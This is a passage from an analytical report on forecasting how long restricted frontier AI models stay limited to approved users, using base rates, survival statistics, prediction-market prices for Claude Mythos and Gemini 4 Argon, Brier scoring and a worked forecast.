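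The chance of release is 2/3 and the chance of replacement is 1/3. Censoring LLaMA at day 144 gave a 100% chance of release because it amounts to assuming that LLaMA would have the same outcome as GPT-2, the only model still restricted at that point. But Meta had published a better model and had little reason to release LLaMA afterward.

The restricted Mythos versions are a more extreme example. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview after 63 days, Mythos 5 after 84 and Mythos 5.1 after 69. The next release, if there is one, will probably be of a newer version, so the main table treats Mythos with fewer safeguards as a single continuing case. If a forecaster instead recorded all three versions as still waiting, their waits in November would be 237, 174 and 90 days, and someone might reasonably expect one of them to be released soon.

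None of the 16 completed waits ended in abandonment, but a sample this small can't rule out the risk. If 17% of restricted models were abandoned, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 16 independent cases. Companies also tend to abandon models before outsiders get them. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Engadget reported that Google had moved on from a planned Gemini 3.5 Pro to Argon. Neither cancelled model has a known start date for outside access, so the calculation can't include them.

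A forecaster with too few cases to estimate a curve for each outcome can assume that each has a constant daily chance. Commey does this for the routes by which an attacker might obtain a substitute for a restricted model, such as theft or a foreign release, and adds the rates. If the daily rates were, for illustration, 1% for release, 0.4% for replacement and 0.1% for abandonment, they would add up to 1.5%. The restricted period would then last 1/0.015, or about 67 days, on average, and would end in release in 1/1.5, or about 67%, of cases. The assumption is crude, since developers are more likely to release a model once the filters are ready or the prices are set.

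### How little a few cases establish

Even with perfect dates, five waits say little about what is normal. Suppose each new wait has an even chance of being shorter or longer than the true median, independently of the others. The span from the shortest observed wait to the longest misses the median only if all *n* waits are longer than it, which has probability (1/2)^*n*, or all are shorter, which has the same probability. The span therefore contains the true median with probability

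1 − 2 × (1/2)^*n* = 1 − 2^(1−*n*).

| Cases | Probability that the span contains the true median | Probability that the next case falls outside the span |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 33% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 22% |

For 2026, this gives a span of 1 to 63 days with about 94% confidence. Dropping the shortest and longest waits narrows the span to somewhere within 10 to 20 days but lowers the confidence to 62.5%. For 2020–2025, with Voice Engine included, the span from the second-shortest to the second-longest wait is 64 to 525 days, with 96% confidence.

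The last column of the table is more useful for forecasting a single model. If the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones, its wait is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 cases. It falls outside the earlier range if it is the shortest or the longest, which has probability 2/(*n* + 1). A forecaster who treats 63 days as the upper limit has a one-in-six chance of being wrong, because the next wait would have to be the longest of six to exceed it.

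All of these figures assume that the cases are independent, which is far from true. OpenAI developed eight of the 14 hosted models, and GitHub's Copilot also ran on an OpenAI model. Google developed four and Anthropic one. Some of this imbalance reflects the companies' release practices. Solaiman found that, in the years up to 2022, OpenAI was the company most likely to restrict a system without closing it completely, while Google and DeepMind most often kept theirs fully closed. Google's early models are therefore mostly missing from the record, and the waits of 2020–2023 largely reflect OpenAI's practices.

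The five 2026 cases also fall within the same seven months, amid the same concern about cyberattacks, and four of them followed the June executive order. Argon and Carbon belong to the same model family and went first to cyber defenders, about a month apart. If Google had run its programme for cyber defenders differently, both waits would probably have changed.

If the correlation between any two of *n* cases is ρ, the cases carry roughly as much information about an average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent cases. With an invented correlation of 0.5, five cases are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Another approach is to count companies instead of models. The median wait in 2026 was 7 days for OpenAI, about two weeks for Google and 63 days for Anthropic. With only these three observations, the confidence that their range contains the median for companies in general falls to 75%.

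### Whether the waits became shorter

The medians of 195 days for 2020–2025 and 13 days for 2026 suggest a dramatic change. Dividing the earlier period shows when it happened.

| Year in which the restriction began | Cases | Median in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 5 | 195 |
| 2024–2025 | 4 | About 208 |
| 2026 | 5 | 13 |

The waits didn't become steadily shorter after 2024. Sora and Voice Engine, both from 2024, had two of the longest waits, and the first short wait was Deep Think's, in November 2025.

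Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference between the 2026 waits and the earlier ones if the cases were independent. Of the 2,002 ways to pick five of the 14 hosted models, only two to four (depending on Carbon's start date) separate short waits from long ones at least as sharply as the 2026 group does, a probability of 0.1% to 0.2%. The evidence is weaker than this probability implies, because the cases aren't independent and the dividing line at the start of 2026 came from looking at the data.

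Long waits are also harder to observe for recent models, because less time has passed since their restricted release. A model released with restricted access in September 2026 could not have completed a 195-day wait by the end of November. This would bias the comparison if many slow models were still restricted, but all five general-purpose models had been released publicly. Adding GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Cyber as censored cases raises the 2026 median only to between 13 and 20 days.

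Memory could account for more of the difference. People are more likely to remember a famous model that stayed closed for a year than a ten-day waiting list from 2021, while short waits from 2026 are still easy to find in the news. Larger datasets have similar problems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which used Epoch AI's list of more than 450 notable models, warned that the list's entry criteria determine which models appear and that the newest ones are added months late.

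Adding six forgotten waits of under 16 days would lower the 2020–2025 median from 195 days to 64. It would take ten waits of 13 days or less to bring it down to the 2026 level. Six seems possible, given how many AI products have had waiting lists, but ten would mean that more than half of the cases from those years are missing from the record. Some of the missing waits were also long. Anthropic opened its first Claude to a limited group of API customers on 14 March 2023 and released Claude 2 to the public 119 days later. Adding that case would lower the median only to 185 days.

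The time to public release has shortened partly because companies changed what they release. The first users of GPT-3 and Copilot had much the same product that everyone got later. In 2026, developers more often gave the public a filtered version and kept the less filtered one for approved users. For example, Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) reported that after Argon's public release, Google was still taking applications from people who wanted it without the cyber filters. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber functions for approved users, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos.

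If the wait ends only when the public gets the model on the same terms as the first users, GPT-5.6 is the only 2026 case that probably qualifies. Carbon might too, since it is unclear how the defenders' version differed from the public one. Between 60% and 80% of the 2026 group would still be restricted at the end of November, so the group would have no median wait. The wait has therefore become much shorter for an accountant or a novelist. A security researcher without approval may be waiting longer than before, though applying for access has become easier.

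The price of access is a less convincing explanation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for consumers as well as developers, but only paying subscribers could use the model in the Gemini app. Free ChatGPT users never got GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*, and received the lighter Luna about a month after Sol's launch. Counting only free access would remove most end dates from 2026, and would remove or delay several earlier ones, because Gemini Ultra, Sora, o3 and Deep Think also opened to paying subscribers.

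Developers may also have stopped announcing models so early, but that would explain little of the drop in the median. OpenAI showed Sora and o3 long before it had a version to sell, and none of the 2026 models was as far from being finished when outsiders got it. Removing Sora, o3 and Copilot, the three cases where an unfinished product was a main cause of the delay, lowers the 2020–2025 median only from 195 days to 185. Unannounced testing wouldn't explain most of the drop either. If every 2026 model had spent another 30 days in confidential government testing before its announced start, the 2026 median would rise from 13 days to 43.

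These adjustments can't correct for models that developers chose not to announce. *How good is Mythos?* noted that small groups of companies very commonly get models weeks before everyone else. If developers that expected a long restricted period became more likely to keep it secret after 2025, the recorded waits would shorten even if the real ones stayed the same.

The two periods remain well apart in every test that uses known cases, so filtered versions of hosted models probably reach the public faster now than they did before late 2025. How much faster is uncertain, and the result applies only to models that developers intend to sell. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep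 such models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One suggested that a company might keep its strongest model and use it to train cheaper ones for customers. The public would then get each new product quickly, but the strongest model would have no release interval because it would never be released.

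## How markets and companies forecast release dates

Traders in prediction markets can take into account details about a particular model that a base rate leaves out, such as a promise from its developer. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise, so a price of 21 cents implies a probability of about 21%, ignoring fees.

Traders bet on the public release of Claude Mythos on two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version of Mythos, on 9 June 2026. Traders who had bet on a release by the end of June won on Polymarket but lost on Kalshi.

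### Polymarket's price before the release

Polymarket opened its first Mythos contracts on 27 March, the day after the leak. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) gives the April prices for the June contract. The May prices come from a copy of the contract on Papermarket and a copy of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Price of Yes | Copy |
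|---|---|---|
| 18 April | 23¢ | Orrery |
| 23 April | 43¢ | Orrery |
| 25 April | 29–34¢ | Orrery |
| 2 May | 21¢ | Papermarket |
| 14 May | 11¢ | Polymarket |

Fable 5 came out 26 days after the last of these prices.

A contract with a deadline should lose value as time passes without a release. Suppose a release was equally likely on each day, and 32% was the right probability on 25 April, with 66 days left. The probability would then have been about 24% on 14 May, with 47 days left. The price had fallen to 11% by then, so traders had also become more pessimistic about a release.

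It is unclear what caused that, or why the price had jumped by about 20 points within a day around 23 April. A few traders may have been enough to move the price. Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) reports 463 traders and about $70,000 of trading in the contract's first month. Between 2 and 14 May, when the price roughly halved, only about $12,000 more was traded. Nearly 90% of the contract's trading came after 14 May.

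The clearest news came on 28 May, when Anthropic said it expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Polymarket apparently listed a contract for release by 15 June within hours, since its price history starts that evening. But Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026) shows the price falling from about 16¢ on 29 May to only 11¢ on 30 May. The model was out by 9 June.

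Better clues appeared in the final days. Octagon AI (2026) linked a rise in Kalshi's prices on 7 June to posts on X and reports that Anthropic would release the model on 9 June. In a play-money market on a "Claude Fable" release by 17 June, copied on Mantic, one trader put the chance of a missed deadline at about 3%, citing an event the next day and versions of the model that were already live. Another still thought a release by the deadline "heavily unlikely".

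Octagon AI's explanations are best read with caution, because its reports are machine-written and sometimes contradict the outcome. One report suggested that the 9 June launch had proved buyers of a Kalshi contract right, but the contract lost nearly all its value that day.

### Why Kalshi's prices collapsed on 9 June

Kalshi's contract required the release of "a model called Mythos" to the public, outside a closed beta. Fable 5 was public but had a different name, and Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, was only for approved users.

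ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) recorded the prices on 3 June. Despite its title, the contracts had deadlines in 2026 and on 1 January 2027. The last two columns come from Octagon AI (2026).

| Release before | 3 June | 9 June, before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | – | 61% | 1% |
| 1 July | 21% | 74% | 3% |
| 1 August | 68% | 89% | 7% |
| 1 November | 94% | 92% | 18% |
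| 1 December | 87% | 89% | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 89% | 92% | 28% |

The prices of 3 June can't all have been right. A release before 1 November is also a release before 1 December, so the later deadline can't have a lower probability. Yet someone could have bought Yes for December at 87¢ and No for November at 6¢, a total of 93¢, and been sure of receiving at least $1. Fees and a shortage of sellers may have prevented anyone from making this profit, since both contracts had traded only about $5,000 in total.

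The larger mistake was about the name. A contract like Kalshi's pays only if two things happen:

P(Yes) = P(public release) × P(the model is called Mythos, given a release).

Neither factor can be lower than the product, so a price of 87% implied at least an 87% chance that the public model would have the Mythos name. But Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and in May it promised "Mythos-class" models. The price should have been lower to account for the possibility of a different name.

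In *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, Hari (2026) estimated in September that a Kalshi contract had a 21% chance of paying out by the end of the year. He multiplied an 85% chance of another Mythos-tier release by a 25% chance that its public version would be called Mythos. At the time, traders were offering to buy the contract at 15¢ and sell it at 24¢.

A price that low can still be somewhat higher than the probability traders assign to a release. Hari calculated that someone betting against a release would risk 86¢ to win 14¢, with the money tied up for four months. A trader who thought the chance of a release was 10% would expect to earn only 4¢ on the 86¢, which may not be enough to make the bet worthwhile.

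### What Polymarket's rules accepted

Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) shows that Polymarket accepted any model that Anthropic "officially describes as a 'Mythos-class' model" in that contract, so Fable 5 clearly qualified.

The contracts for 15 and 30 June are harder to explain. Their rules required either that the model be named "Claude Mythos" or that Anthropic or credible reporting confirm it was the model in the March leak. Fable 5 had a different name and was a safeguarded successor to the leaked model. Nolan called it Anthropic's first Mythos-tier model for the general public, but that description does not identify it as the leaked model. A strict reader could have decided that neither contract should pay out.

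Traders treated the question as settled anyway. Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026) shows Yes trading at 99.9¢ after the launch under the older wording, with no clarification, and lists the 30 June contract at 100%. Polymarket later wrote in another contract's rules that Fable 5 was "also known as 'Claude Mythos'". The broader "Mythos-class" wording therefore explains the 9 June result but not, by itself, the results of the older contracts. It is unclear whether Polymarket adopted the broader wording before or after Anthropic's announcement.

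Kalshi's rule appears to have stayed the same, since the decisive words are identical in ClearMarket's 3 June copy and Hari's 1 September copy. According to Octagon AI, some traders thought Kalshi was enforcing the name requirement arbitrarily to avoid paying. The requirement was not new, but ClearMarket noted that the rules didn't specify a source for deciding the result.

The markets also settle disputes differently. Kalshi's staff decide its disputes, while Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token rule on ambiguous cases. A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket as a hedge would have lost both bets.

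Kalshi later offered a separate contract on the next model in Anthropic's "Mythos tier", which a model under the Fable brand could also satisfy. It paid out on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The older contract stayed open because Mythos 5.1 was still restricted. Kalshi had already settled that contract's 1 September deadline as No. Enterprise customers had been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security since 21 August, but a product built on Mythos did not count as a release of Mythos.

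The June launch also settled a Polymarket bet on a different name, Claude 5. Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* shows that the contract accepted a recognised successor to Claude 4 and also resolved to Yes.

### Scoring the prices

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the distance between a probability and what happened:

B = (*p* − *o*)².

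Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The usual measure for several forecasts is the average of their scores.

| Contract and date of price | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 30 June, on 25 April | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Polymarket, by 30 June, on 2 May | 21% | Yes | 0.62 |
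| Polymarket, by 30 June, on 14 May | 11% | Yes | 0.79 |
| Kalshi, before 1 July, on 3 June | 21% | No | 0.04 |
| Kalshi, before 1 July, on 9 June | 74% | No | 0.55 |

A probability of 21% scored 0.62 on Polymarket and 0.04 on Kalshi. Kalshi's traders were not necessarily better informed on 3 June, and three days later the price of the same contract reached 60%. The 3 June price scored well only because Anthropic chose another name, and it would also have scored 0.62 under Polymarket's rule.

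A single very bad score, like the one for 14 May or 9 June, doesn't show that a market is badly calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 11% chance happen about 11% of the time. Even a well-calibrated market will therefore sometimes give an 11% chance to an event that happens, and each of those forecasts scores 0.79.

The expected Brier score shows how much of a result can be luck. If the true probability is *q*, it is

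*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability, and the second is the penalty for getting that probability wrong. Suppose the true chance on 14 May was 30% and traders said 11%. Their error would have added only 0.036 to the expected score. The actual score would have been 0.01 or 0.79 depending on the outcome, a gap more than 20 times as large as the penalty.

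Testing calibration takes many separate events. If 20 independent contracts were correctly priced at 11%, about two would resolve Yes, and the chance of six or more doing so would be about 2%. Polymarket had Mythos contracts for 9, 10, 12, 15 and 30 June and for 31 July, but the launch of Fable 5 resolved all six to Yes, so they count as one event in such a test.

### Other bets on Anthropic's release dates

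A few more prices give a slightly broader test. *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence* (Miller, 2026) gives the price of a contract on the exact release date of Claude Opus 4.7. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) covers that model's suspension under the US government's order. The remaining prices are for contracts on the release date of the next Mythos-class model after Fable 5. They come from Polymarket's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?* (2026) and from copies on Orrery dated 8 August and 21 August (Orrery, 2026).

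| Event | Date of price | Probability | Happened in time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 released on 16 April | 15 April | 46% | Yes | 0.29 |
| Fable 5 restored by 30 June | 24 June | 41% | No, 1 July | 0.17 |
| Next Mythos-class model by 31 July | 10 June | 47% | No | 0.22 |
| The same by 31 August | 10 June | 63% | No, 1 September | 0.40 |
| The same by 30 September | 10 June | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
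| The same by 15 September | 8 August | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| The same by 9 September | 21 August | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |

The release date of Fable 5.1 determines the results in the last five rows. The seven scores average 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. But they cover only three separate events, and the three prices from 10 June came from a new market with less than $500 of trading.

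Two forecasts missed by one day. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 31 August, the 63% forecast would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.40. Scoring against one deadline exaggerates small differences in timing, so it is fairer to score a forecaster's probabilities for several dates.

Traders also became less confident about the next Mythos-class model before it appeared. In June, they gave it a 63% chance of release by the end of August. In August, they gave it only a 40% to 45% chance of release by dates in September. The price for Fable 5's release had fallen in the same way in May. Developers often give little notice, so silence may be weaker evidence of a delay than traders assumed in both cases, but two launches by one company are too few to rely on this.

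Automated forecasts add little here. After the June launch, Octagon AI compared Kalshi's prices with its own model's probabilities. For a public release of Mythos before 2027, the model's probability was 16.6% and the market's was 28%. Across all six deadlines Octagon listed, the model's figure was 57% to 60% of the market's, which looks more like a correction to the price than an independent forecast.

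### Company statements as forecasts

A developer knows more than traders about how close its model is to release, and it makes the final decision. It also has a reason to sound optimistic, because customers may wait for its model instead of buying a rival's. The table lists each company's statement and what happened.

| Developer and statement | Date | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the largest GPT-2 in "a few months" | 20 August 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 77 |
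| OpenAI: DALL-E 2 as a product that summer, Altman hoped | April 2022 | Paid beta on 20 July, open to everyone on 28 September | About 3–6 months |
| Google: Gemini Ultra early in the new year | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 |
| OpenAI: o3 shortly after o3-mini, itself due around the end of January | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| OpenAI: no separate release of o3 | February 2025 | Reversed on 4 April, released on 16 April | – |
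| Google: Gemini 3 Deep Think "in the coming weeks" | 18 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 16 |
| Anthropic: Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks" | 28 May 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks" | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| Anthropic: Mythos for approved security users "in the near future" | 1 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 35 |

In all three cases, "in the coming weeks" meant about two weeks. If the phrase counts as a forecast of release within four weeks, all three forecasts were correct. Laplace's rule of succession, a cautious way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure. It gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that the next such promise will be kept.

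Against that record, the 30 May price of 11¢ for a release by 15 June looks far too low. But traders then had only the Deep Think example from this table, and some may have doubted that a "Mythos-class" model would satisfy the contract's older wording. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) described the promise as covering new models with cyber capabilities comparable to Mythos. That description proved fairly accurate, but someone reading the contract could take it as a reason to bet on No.

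The o3 statements were much less accurate, since o3 came out 75 days after o3-mini. OpenAI was still deciding what to sell, while the three "coming weeks" promises were about nearly finished products.

Companies can also meet a deadline by changing the product, as Anthropic did when it accepted overly broad filters on Fable 5. It kept its promise for ordinary customers, but customers who needed the model's security abilities had to wait longer.

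Vaguer statements are less useful because they can hardly be wrong. Google promised wider access to Gemini 4 Argon "as soon as possible", and it took 13 days, but it could have taken 90 without breaking the promise. A forecaster who wants to score such statements has to choose a time limit in advance, because otherwise it is easy to count any delay as "soon".

### A forecast from Anthropic's release rhythm

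Shortly after the March leak, the blogger jacobbrooke95 published a detailed forecast for Mythos, *When Will Claude Mythos Ship?* The post started with the dates of nine Anthropic releases from March 2024 to February 2026. New versions of Claude Sonnet, the middle model, had come out about every four months. The last two gaps between versions of Opus, the larger model, were 6 and 2.5 months.

The blogger could not use this rhythm to predict a date for Mythos, because it was the first model in a new tier above Opus and had no earlier version to count from. The blogger instead based the date on Anthropic's Code with Claude conference, where Claude 4 had launched in May 2025 and which would next open in San Francisco on 6 May 2026. The blogger also cited hiring for sales and deployment, a new partner programme, competition from OpenAI and Google, and signs that Anthropic was tightening the cyber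 safeguards on Opus 4.6.

| Scenario | Timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 15–30 April | 10% |
| Base case | Announcement on 6 May, public access during May and June | 60% |
| Cautious | July to September | 20% |
| Delayed or restructured | October or later | 10% |

The blogger was 65% confident of an announcement on 6 May and expected some developers to get access within 48 hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before even the aggressive scenario began, and gave it only to selected organisations. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, within the period the post gave for broad access.

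How good the forecast was depends on what gets scored.

| What counts | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement on 6 May | 65% | No | 0.42 |
| The whole base case, including the announcement | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Public access by 30 June, counting only the base case | 60% | Yes, if Fable 5 qualifies | 0.16 |

The blogger forecast public access much more accurately than Polymarket's traders did weeks later with more information. The method probably deserves only part of the credit, because the post treated the launch as a marketing decision and expected announcement and access to come almost together, as they had for Claude 4. The nine earlier releases were a poor comparison for a model that Anthropic would restrict for 63 days while it built filters.

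Some of the reasoning was sound, however. The blogger named the safety evaluation as the main uncertainty and interpreted the stricter filters on Opus 4.6 as preparation for a more dangerous model. Anthropic did later test its new cyber blocks on Opus 4.7 before releasing Fable 5. The blogger also said in advance that confidence in 6 May would rise to 80% if the conference agenda mentioned new models and fall to 40% if it covered only existing products.

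Fable 5 came out the day before Code with Claude opened in Tokyo, but this gives the conference theory only a little support. Anthropic had scheduled three of these conferences between 6 May and 10 June, in San Francisco, London and Tokyo, so a day chosen at random from that period had about a one-in-five chance of falling within a day of an opening.

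## A worked forecast for one restricted model

On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders and said that paying customers would get it later. The forecast here estimates the wait from earlier cases, then adjusts for what Google had announced. It uses only information that was public by that day.

### The question and the end date

We forecast whether Google will let any paying customer in the supported countries use Argon without individual approval by 14 October (14 days), 30 October (30 days) or 29 December (90 days).

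A safeguarded version counts if Google calls it Argon. Requiring the defenders' version would make the question nearly pointless, because Google planned to "iterate on guardrails" before the wider release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Other Gemini 4 models don't count, however capable they are.

If Argon rolls out gradually, we count the wait as over on the day the first group of paying customers starts to get it. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra gradually, and Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* explained that having an eligible plan did not guarantee immediate access.

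Reusing the wording of an existing contract would have been risky. The first sentence of a Polymarket contract on Gemini 4.0, copied on Orrery, specified a "Gemini 4.0 Flash model", and Argon was not a Flash model. The contract did exclude closed betas, so the release to defenders could not have settled it.

### Two comparison sets

Three general-purpose hosted models started restricted in 2026 and reached the public by 30 September. Astra took 1 day, GPT-5.6 took 13, and Claude Mythos Preview took 63, if Fable 5 counts as its release. The nine hosted cases from 2020–2025 bring the total to 12.

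All three 2026 models reached public release within 90 days, but three cases are too few to justify a forecast of 100%. The estimates below therefore use Laplace's rule of succession.

| Deadline | 2026 models that met it | Estimate | All hosted models that met it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 of 3 | 60% | 2 of 12 | 21% |
| 30 days | 2 of 3 | 60% | 3 of 12 | 29% |
| 90 days | 3 of 3 | 80% | 5 of 12 | 43% |

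Neither set includes models that developers offered only for specialist work. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had restricted that model to governments and trusted partners in July, with no published price or general release date. SiliconANGLE reported that a later version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, was available through Google's Fairwind Program for defenders. Both are poor comparisons for Argon, which Google had said it would sell to ordinary customers.

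Leaving them out makes a large difference, though. The 14-day estimate would fall from 60% to 38% if the 2026 set also included both Flash Cyber models and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's restricted biology model, and all three stayed restricted for at least 14 days.

The two sets can be combined with a weight *w* on the 2026 models:

P = *w* × P(2026 models) + (1 − *w*) × P(all hosted models).

A weight of 70% seems reasonable because the 2026 models were closer to finished products than Sora or GitHub Copilot had been, and their developers already had some experience with cyber filters. The remaining 30% allows for the chance that three short or moderate waits were partly luck.

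| Weight on the 2026 models | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 41% | 44% | 61% |
| 70% | 48% | 51% | 69% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Each extra ten percentage points of weight on the 2026 models adds about four points to the 14-day probability. Those models also belong to the larger set, so their actual influence is somewhat greater than 70%. The data don't determine the right weight, and 50% would also be reasonable.

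### Adjusting for what was known on 30 September

Odds are easier to adjust than probabilities. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 48% is odds of about 0.94. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if Argon met the deadline than if it missed it. The factors in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
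|---|---|---|---|
| Published prices and named paying groups | × 2 | × 2 | × 3 |
| No date, and unfinished safeguards | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| Government process under way | × 0.8 | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
| Google's trouble with its previous flagship | × 0.9 | × 0.9 | × 0.8 |
| All four together | × 0.72 | × 1.15 | × 2.16 |
| **Probability after adjustment** | **40%** | **54%** | **83%** |

For the 14-day deadline, 0.94 × 0.72 gives odds of 0.68, and 0.68/1.68 is 40%.

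Google had set an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, both of which would later double. It had also named the first paying groups. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* recorded that OpenAI had also published prices during the short GPT-5.6 preview. But Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview too, and the public never got that model, so the named groups are better evidence than the price alone. Both are stronger evidence that Google intended to sell Argon than that it was ready to do so that week, so the factor is largest for the 90-day deadline.

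Kavukcuoglu's announcement said only that Argon was "rolling out soon", while OpenAI had promised GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks". By the time the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards. Google still had a lot of work to do, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. It wanted to prevent misuse in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and to make the model more resistant to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). It was also securing its test environments and monitoring the model's reasoning and actions so that it could stop a task if necessary. Two weeks is a short time for all of that, although Google may have been nearly finished.

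A forecaster could not tell whether the US government's voluntary review had to end before Google opened Argon to customers. The factor is no lower than 0.8 because the government had also been involved with GPT-5.6, and the wait for that model was short.

The last adjustment is a small reduction, mainly to allow for the chance that Google would abandon Argon as it had its previous attempt at a flagship. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the next major model would come out in June. That model, widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still missing four weeks before the Argon announcement (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*) and never appeared (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Mills also mentioned a Bloomberg report, which Google called inaccurate, that some employees found Argon's performance lacking. But Argon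 was already with partners, while Gemini 3.5 Pro had run into trouble before any known outsider had it.

Some of this evidence is already in the base rate, because GPT-5.6 also had published prices and government involvement, and that is a reason to keep the factors moderate. The results are still sensitive to the factors. If the first factor for the 14-day deadline were 4 instead of 2, the probability would be 57%. Anyone choosing the factors after the release also knows the outcome, and can't be sure it didn't influence their choice.

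### Updating as the days pass

If Argon is still restricted after *t* days, the chance of a release within the next *s* days is

P(release by *t* + *s* | none by *t*) = 1 − S(*t* + *s*)/S(*t*).

The adjusted forecast gives S(*t*), the chance that Argon is still restricted after *t* days, as S(14) = 0.60, S(30) = 0.46 and S(90) = 0.17. For the days in between, the simplest assumption is a constant daily chance of release within each stretch, which is about 3.6% for the first 14 days and 1.6% after that.

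S(10) is 0.694 and S(17) is 0.571, so on day 10 the chance of a release in the next week is 1 − 0.571/0.694, or 18%. On day 30, it is 1 − 0.410/0.460, or 11%.

| Still restricted on | Release in the next 7 days | Release by day 30 | Release by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 23% | 54% | 83% |
| Day 10 | 18% | 34% | 76% |
| Day 30 | 11% | – | 63% |

The chance of release in the next week falls as the wait goes on, because a longer wait makes it more likely that the model has a serious problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of restricted models are nearly ready and have a 50% chance of release each week, while the other half have a serious problem and a 5% chance. At the start, a model has a 27.5% chance of release in the coming week. After four weeks, most of the nearly ready models have been released, and they make up only 7% of those still restricted. The chance for the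 following week is then about 8%, even though no individual model has become harder to release.

News can outweigh this effect. If Google had announced on day 10 that its final safety test would end on day 14, the chance of release in the following week should have gone up.

It is better not to put the raw record straight into the formula. None of the 12 earlier hosted models opened between day 30 and day 37, so the raw figures would give Argon a zero chance of opening that week, only because the list is short.

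### The outcome on day 13

Google opened Argon to paying customers on Tuesday 13 October, according to Exame's *Google libera 'Gemini 4 Argon', modelo de IA mais avançado da empresa* (2026). CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* put the release on Wednesday. Either date would meet the 14-day deadline.

All three questions resolved to Yes. The Brier scores were 0.36 for 14 days, 0.21 for 30 days and 0.03 for 90 days, an average of 0.20. The unadjusted probabilities of 48%, 51% and 69% would have given the same average, because the adjustments improved the two longer forecasts but made the shortest one worse.

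One release is weak evidence for or against the method. If Google had taken two more days, the 14-day forecast would have scored 0.16 instead of 0.36. The result is more useful for updating the weights, if we treat them as degrees of belief in the two sets. A release within 14 days was 2.8 times as likely under the 2026 estimate as under the estimate for all hosted models, so by Bayes' rule the weight on the 2026 set should rise from 70% to 87%.

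A published forecast for Gemini 4 was much less accurate. FutureSearch's *Gemini 4 general availability date* put the median date for the flagship at 15 June 2027 and gave only a 10% chance of a release by 15 March that year. Google released Argon five months before the March date. FutureSearch had reasoned from a report that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, began on 21 July 2026. Either that report was about a different model in the family, or Google needed far less time than FutureSearch allowed. One miss doesn't discredit the approach, but a forecaster who kept those dates after 30 September would have been ignoring better evidence, because by then outsiders had the model and Google had set its price.

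### The same method on the other 2026 models

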